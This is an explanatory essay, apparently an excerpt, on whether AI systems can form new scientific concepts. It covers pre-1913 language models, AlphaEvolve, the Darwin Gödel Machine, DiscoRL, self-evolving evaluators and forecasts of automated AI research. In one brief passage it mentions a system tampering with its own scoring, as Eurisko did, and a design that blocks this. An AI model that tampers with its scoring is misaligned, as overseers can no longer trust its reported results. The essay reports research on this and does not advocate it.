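A modern model can recognise a known theory even when the question is disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a paper from October 2026, gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of explanations and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Across three historical cases and two invented ones, the model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names. With neutral names,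 its score fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. But it still got the relativity pair right every time, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. The model was fairly small, and a larger one would presumably recognise relativity even more easily.

The best models have a good knowledge of physics, including the theory they would have to discover, so the problem is not a lack of physics either. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 physics answers that tests had marked wrong and found that only 12 contained real physics errors by the models.

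### A physicist from 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. According to 张, Hla hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

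The model sometimes came close to the right idea. It suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. But it did not develop this into a theory, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without explaining the observations.

In June 2026, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues described a better-controlled model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on English texts from 1700 to 1913, removing library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. They also avoided a weakness in Hla's model, which had learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern language model. Apart from a short list of common words, every answer in TypewriterLM's instruction training uses only words from an old source.

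Even so, some later knowledge got in. The model had learned of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a series of volumes that began before 1913, because the library had dated the whole series by its first year. When the model was tested on more than a thousand events after the cutoff, its answers showed knowledge of at most 0.6 per cent of them. *Introducing talkie* presents Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930 that could still name the American president of 1936. Talkie could not take the Einstein test anyway, because its cutoff comes after relativity.

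Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM and several other models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. They did not ask TypewriterLM to find relativity, and it would be a weak candidate for that task.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
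| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

The modern wording of the questions puts the older models at a disadvantage but probably does not explain the whole gap. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's texts. The collection also leaves out texts in other languages, and Einstein and many of the physicists he answered wrote in German.

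### What a pass or a failure would show

Hla's failure is therefore weak evidence about AI in general, since a person who struggled with school science would not have found relativity either. A failure would be strong evidence only if the same model had shown that it could do the ordinary physics of its time, such as solving problems from a textbook of 1900. Training a model to that level may be difficult because the supply of old text is limited. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while leading modern models learn from trillions.

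Passing the test would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make the jump to general relativity, but only if the model had to make that jump itself. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late to ensure this. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to argue that gravity bends light, so a model with access to all the texts up to 1911 could read about the jump. It would still have to find the curved geometry and the equations, which took Einstein until 1915. Hla's earlier cutoff keeps the jump out of the texts, but giving the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment reintroduces it.

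If researchers generate 100,000 answers and pick out the one that resembles relativity, they have used hindsight to do the evaluation themselves. A stricter test would require the system to choose its own best theory and derive a number from it, such as the 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers knew about this discrepancy before 1900, and general relativity gives the figure without any adjustable quantity.

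Even a clean pass would be only one case, from a period when the necessary mathematics of curved spaces already existed. Shalyt and colleagues suggest also testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as *ULTRADISCOVERY* does. They point out that if AI can find simple theories in such worlds and rediscover old ones, but finds no comparable new ones in the real world, the obstacle may be physics itself. The remaining laws might be too complicated, or too expensive to test, for anyone to find.

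Another way to avoid leaks is to use problems that nobody has fully solved. *EurekaBench* (2026) uses scientific problems, chosen with specialists, that people can only partly explain. Agents have to find the mechanism by running repeated experiments. But the specialists must decide in advance what would count as an insight, so an unexpected explanation might score badly.

### Two or three decades

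Cao expects AI to need at least 20 to 30 years before it can do Nobel-level work independently. He thinks the obstacles include slow experiments and today's systems' lack of reliable causal reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. For example, he says that merely rewording a question may change a language model's answer about what causes what. He also suspects that no computer can form a new abstract concept, even in principle.

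He offers no proof of this last suspicion, and DreamCoder, which forms simple concepts by ordinary computation, is some evidence against it. Cao's time estimate is also a personal judgment, made in August 2026, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis about 25 years earlier than Tao had forecast. But software checked that proof, while a theory of nature has to be tested by experiment. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a theory needs, but it cannot make a clinical trial or a particle accelerator run as fast as a proof checker like Lean.

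Many Nobel Prizes reward an instrument, a material or a measurement rather than a new theory, and an automated laboratory might produce one of those much sooner. Evidence for a new law can take longer to arrive than the entire period Cao's forecast covers. In 1964, Peter Higgs, François Englert and others proposed the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass. Physicists did not detect the particle it predicts until 2012, after building a 27-kilometre accelerator.

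## Whether AI that improves AI finds new ideas

Experiments are usually much faster in AI research than in particle physics. A system can change a program, run it and get a score within minutes or hours. The results can also make the system better at research, because a better way to search for programs helps it look for the next improvement. Good's intelligence explosion depends on gains that build on one another like this. Such gains could come from new concepts, but they could also come from faster search with concepts that people supplied.

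### When gains build on gains

Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round of self-improvement, and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the round before. Unless $r$ is exactly 1, the total gain after $n$ rounds is

$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots + 10r^{n-1} = 10\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10/0.2 = 50, which it never passes. If $r$ is 1.1, the total grows without limit.

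| Rounds | Total if *r* = 0.8 | Total if *r* = 1 | Total if *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 573 |
| 50 | just under 50 | 500 | 11,639 |

The ratio rises when one improvement makes the next one easier. A better tool for editing code helps with every later edit, and training that uses less compute leaves more for experiments. A new concept could raise the ratio most, by letting the system find improvements it could not find before. The ratio falls when the system has already made the easy improvements, when it depends on a part it cannot change, or when its score gets close to the maximum.

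Progress can slow even when each round gains more than the last, if the rounds also take longer. With $r$ at 1.1, the twentieth round gains about six times as much as the first, but if each round takes twice as long as the one before, it also takes more than 500,000 times as long. Even a ratio above 1 would not show that a system was forming concepts, because points don't measure ideas.

### AlphaEvolve

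Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, improves a population of programs in a loop (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). A language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions. An evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. The best versions become the starting points for the next round.

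One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a faster way to multiply matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

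The 48-step method can be reused on larger matrices, because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. Applying it twice multiplies 16 × 16 matrices in 48 × 48 = 2,304 steps, compared with 2,401 for Strassen's method. But it is an algorithm rather than a theory, and it doesn't explain why 48 steps are enough or show whether 47 would be.

AlphaEvolve has also improved the systems it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that Google now uses AlphaEvolve's algorithms in critical parts of its infrastructure. One of them cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 per cent. This is a case of AI improving AI, but one gain is not enough to calculate the ratio $r$. For $r$ to be above 1, the next model would have to find a larger saving.

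### Constructions that people could build on

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best example it could. They also used a "generalizer mode", in which a single program had to produce good examples for many sizes of a problem. This rewards a general rule over a list of answers, much as varying the starting piles does in Nim.

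The generalizer mode worked well on a version of the Kakeya problem for finite grids. In a grid with $p$ points along each of three dimensions, which wraps around at the edges, the task is to find a small set that contains a complete line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime $p$ that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

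points. For $p$ = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. The improvement on earlier work is small, since the first two terms were already known, but the construction covers infinitely many cases.

AlphaEvolve also helped people find a new idea in a related problem about Nikodym sets. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through it. AlphaEvolve built a promising set in three dimensions from surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, which made the construction general, and added an argument from probability. The result was better than both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best one previously known. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, developed it in a separate paper.

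The researchers also influenced what AlphaEvolve found. On a two-dimensional Nikodym problem, it fell short of the best known construction until they told it what size was possible. It then found several constructions of about that size. Georgiev and colleagues report that expert advice almost always significantly improved the results. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights".

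Setting up one of their problems usually took a few hours at most. Researchers could state most of them as a search for a largest or smallest value, which makes an evaluator fairly easy to write. Other goals take longer to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### New structure or better tuning

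A higher score may come from a new idea or from better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve and classified every change to a program. The most common kind of change was tuning, such as replacing one number with another. Changes to a program's basic structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines a system added were ones it had deleted earlier.

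The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard method with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one case, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. A simpler method could therefore have replaced much of the later search with far fewer attempts.

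This is good evidence that a score can keep rising when a system is no longer finding new ideas. It applies less directly to AlphaEvolve, which the researchers did not test. Their runs had only 100 rounds each, whereas AlphaEvolve may use thousands of samples from a stronger model.

AlphaEvolve's work on Ramsey numbers includes both known and new ideas. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either *m* people who all know each other or *n* people who are all strangers to each other. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve's search programs with earlier ones written by people. Two of AlphaEvolve's programs start from the same algebraic structures as the human ones, while another uses a new heuristic.

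### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its own coding agent. It chooses an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores on programming tasks and few descendants. The agent studies records of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on the tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

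In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent after 80 rounds of self-improvement. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When the original agent made every change instead, early gains soon tapered off, which suggests that improving the agent that makes the changes helped the gains continue. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same program to improve, with the same budget.

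The archive also helped. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The new features included tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing specific text, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. These features also helped when the researchers switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. But programmers already knew these techniques, so the system had found a good combination of familiar methods.

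People chose the language model, the tests and the rules for running the archive, and the agents could not change them. The agents could use the model more effectively but could not train it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the code that trains the model, which would remove one of the limits on the ratio.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

DiscoRL, one of the successes Silver lists, changes how agents learn. Reinforcement-learning agents normally follow an update rule that people designed. Most of these rules use the concept of value, the reward an agent can expect from a situation. In Nim, for example, a position might have a value of 0.9 if the program estimates a 90% chance of winning from it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to concepts like value.

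For DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had agents make some predictions that had no meaning assigned in advance. A separate neural network, the meta-network, determined how each agent should change its predictions and its policy. The process worked as follows:

1. The meta-network started with random settings, so it began as a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents learned with this rule, each in its own environment.
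3. The researchers' program measured how well the agents performed and adjusted the meta-network so that agents would learn better.

As the rule improved, the predictions, which had started with no set meaning, came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how uncertain the agent would be in its later choices.

The rule also worked outside its training environments. The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and the second, Disco103, on a larger and harder set of environments. They tested both on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. The rule was better than or competitive with the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, and it improved as the researchers added more varied training environments.

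DiscoRL is perhaps the best example of a self-improvement method creating something like a concept. Nobody specified what the agents should predict, and agents in new environments can reuse the result. But the concept is hidden in a network, as AlphaZero's chess concepts were, and people need to interpret it before they can build on it. People also chose the environments, the rewards and the process that trained the meta-network. DiscoRL did not use the rule it discovered to train the meta-network, so it improved learning once, not recursively.

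A discovered rule can be easier to read if it is ordinary code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. One of them, VAD-CFR, discounts past results more or less heavily depending on how volatile they are. A person can take an idea like this from the code and try it elsewhere. VAD-CFR is still a refinement of a known family of algorithms, however.

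### Changing the test along with the agent

All these systems depend on a measure of success that they cannot change. Alex Iacob said in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* in July 2026 that a fixed test eventually becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents.

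The search runs in periods. In each period, one evaluator grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system edits copies of the evaluator and tests them on examples that people have labelled, such as papers marked as accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the system switches to the evaluator that does best on these examples and deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

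The fixed examples limit how much accuracy can be lost when an evaluator is replaced. If every evaluator's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most four points worse than the old evaluator, because the test could overrate the new one by two points and underrate the old one by two. The system also cannot edit its scoring code, which guards against the kind of tampering that Lenat found in Eurisko.

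The gains varied by task:

- **Programming.** The best agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks on a test called DeepSWE. A search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 per cent.
- **Writing papers.** A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the evolved writer's papers on average, up from 21.8 per cent for a writer evolved with a fixed evaluator. The individual reviewers ranged from 5 to 86 per cent.
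- **Writing proofs.** The evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-built system 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

The evolved paper reviewer may be more important than the writer. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers. The new system collected AI papers that one of its replaced reviewers had accepted, and it rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80 per cent of the time. However, a reviewer could achieve this by marking down an AI's writing style, without getting better at judging ideas.

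Iacob and colleagues measured whether AI reviewers accepted the papers, not whether the papers contained a new concept. Their system goes a step beyond Cao and Yang's level L2 because it revises its own evaluators, but it still tests those evaluators against human decisions. It has no safeguard for papers whose ideas human reviewers would fail to recognise. The team calls the work preliminary and says that much longer runs are needed to show what the method can achieve.

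### Open-ended research questions

A direct way to test an AI researcher is to give it a question that people have recently answered in unpublished work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resembles a model's training data.

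Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 of model use, separate computing power for experiments and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed despite having the technical skill they needed. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every software problem on their own. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early ideas. But they rejected promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued from these failures that no method of the kind it was looking for could work.

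AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own review system never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. This differs from Cao and Yang's verifier gap because the agents had useful criticism and failed to act on it. The AI reviewers had no good paper to accept, so it is unclear how good they were.

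Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was close. They released the reviews and records of the agents' work so others can check their interpretation.

OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems with the second question, though it found a more realistic set of data. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Both companies have since released stronger models, so AI may already be able to do more than these results show.

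### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will do such research well. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave more cautious estimates in a debate that Patel published. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study of open-ended research, take another view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

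| Forecaster | AI research | Wider abilities and effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down | a 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Patel | AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years | AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 |
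| Erdil | about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | a median estimate of 2040 for full automation |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | automation is a serious prospect but may not lead to superintelligence | human and organisational change will largely set the pace |

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. How much this matters depends on which parts of the work AI speeds up. Suppose programming and experiments take 60 per cent of a project's time, and choosing questions and interpreting results take the other 40 per cent. If AI makes programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 46 per cent as long as before. Even if they took no time, the project would be only two and a half times as fast.

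Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the slow 40 per cent will increasingly limit progress. But AI research may not need much open-ended thinking. A laboratory might improve its models through thousands of small gains on measurable goals, and AI could then automate most of the work without forming a new theory. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

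Patel was persuaded largely by how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. That progress is a good reason to expect rapid advances in parts of AI research where a program can score each attempt, but a weaker reason to expect new theories in every field by 2030, because the proofs answered questions people had posed and did not depend on experiments. The AI Futures Project's forecast about "virtually all tasks" would include developing theories, but a faster AI laboratory is only indirect evidence for that part of the forecast.

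Erdil's estimate of 2040 is for full automation, a much higher standard than producing one important theory. A system could invent a useful framework in physics while people still did many other jobs, so the forecast is compatible with AI producing new theories well before 2040.

Automated AI research could still help other sciences by producing the new training method that Genewein and colleagues think may be needed to overcome the abstraction barrier. The AI doing the research would need a measurable target, perhaps a large collection of artificial worlds like *ULTRADISCOVERY*, each with a different hidden concept. Success in worlds not used for training would be evidence of a general ability to form concepts. Researchers would then have to test whether the method also worked on nature, where nobody has chosen the concept in advance.
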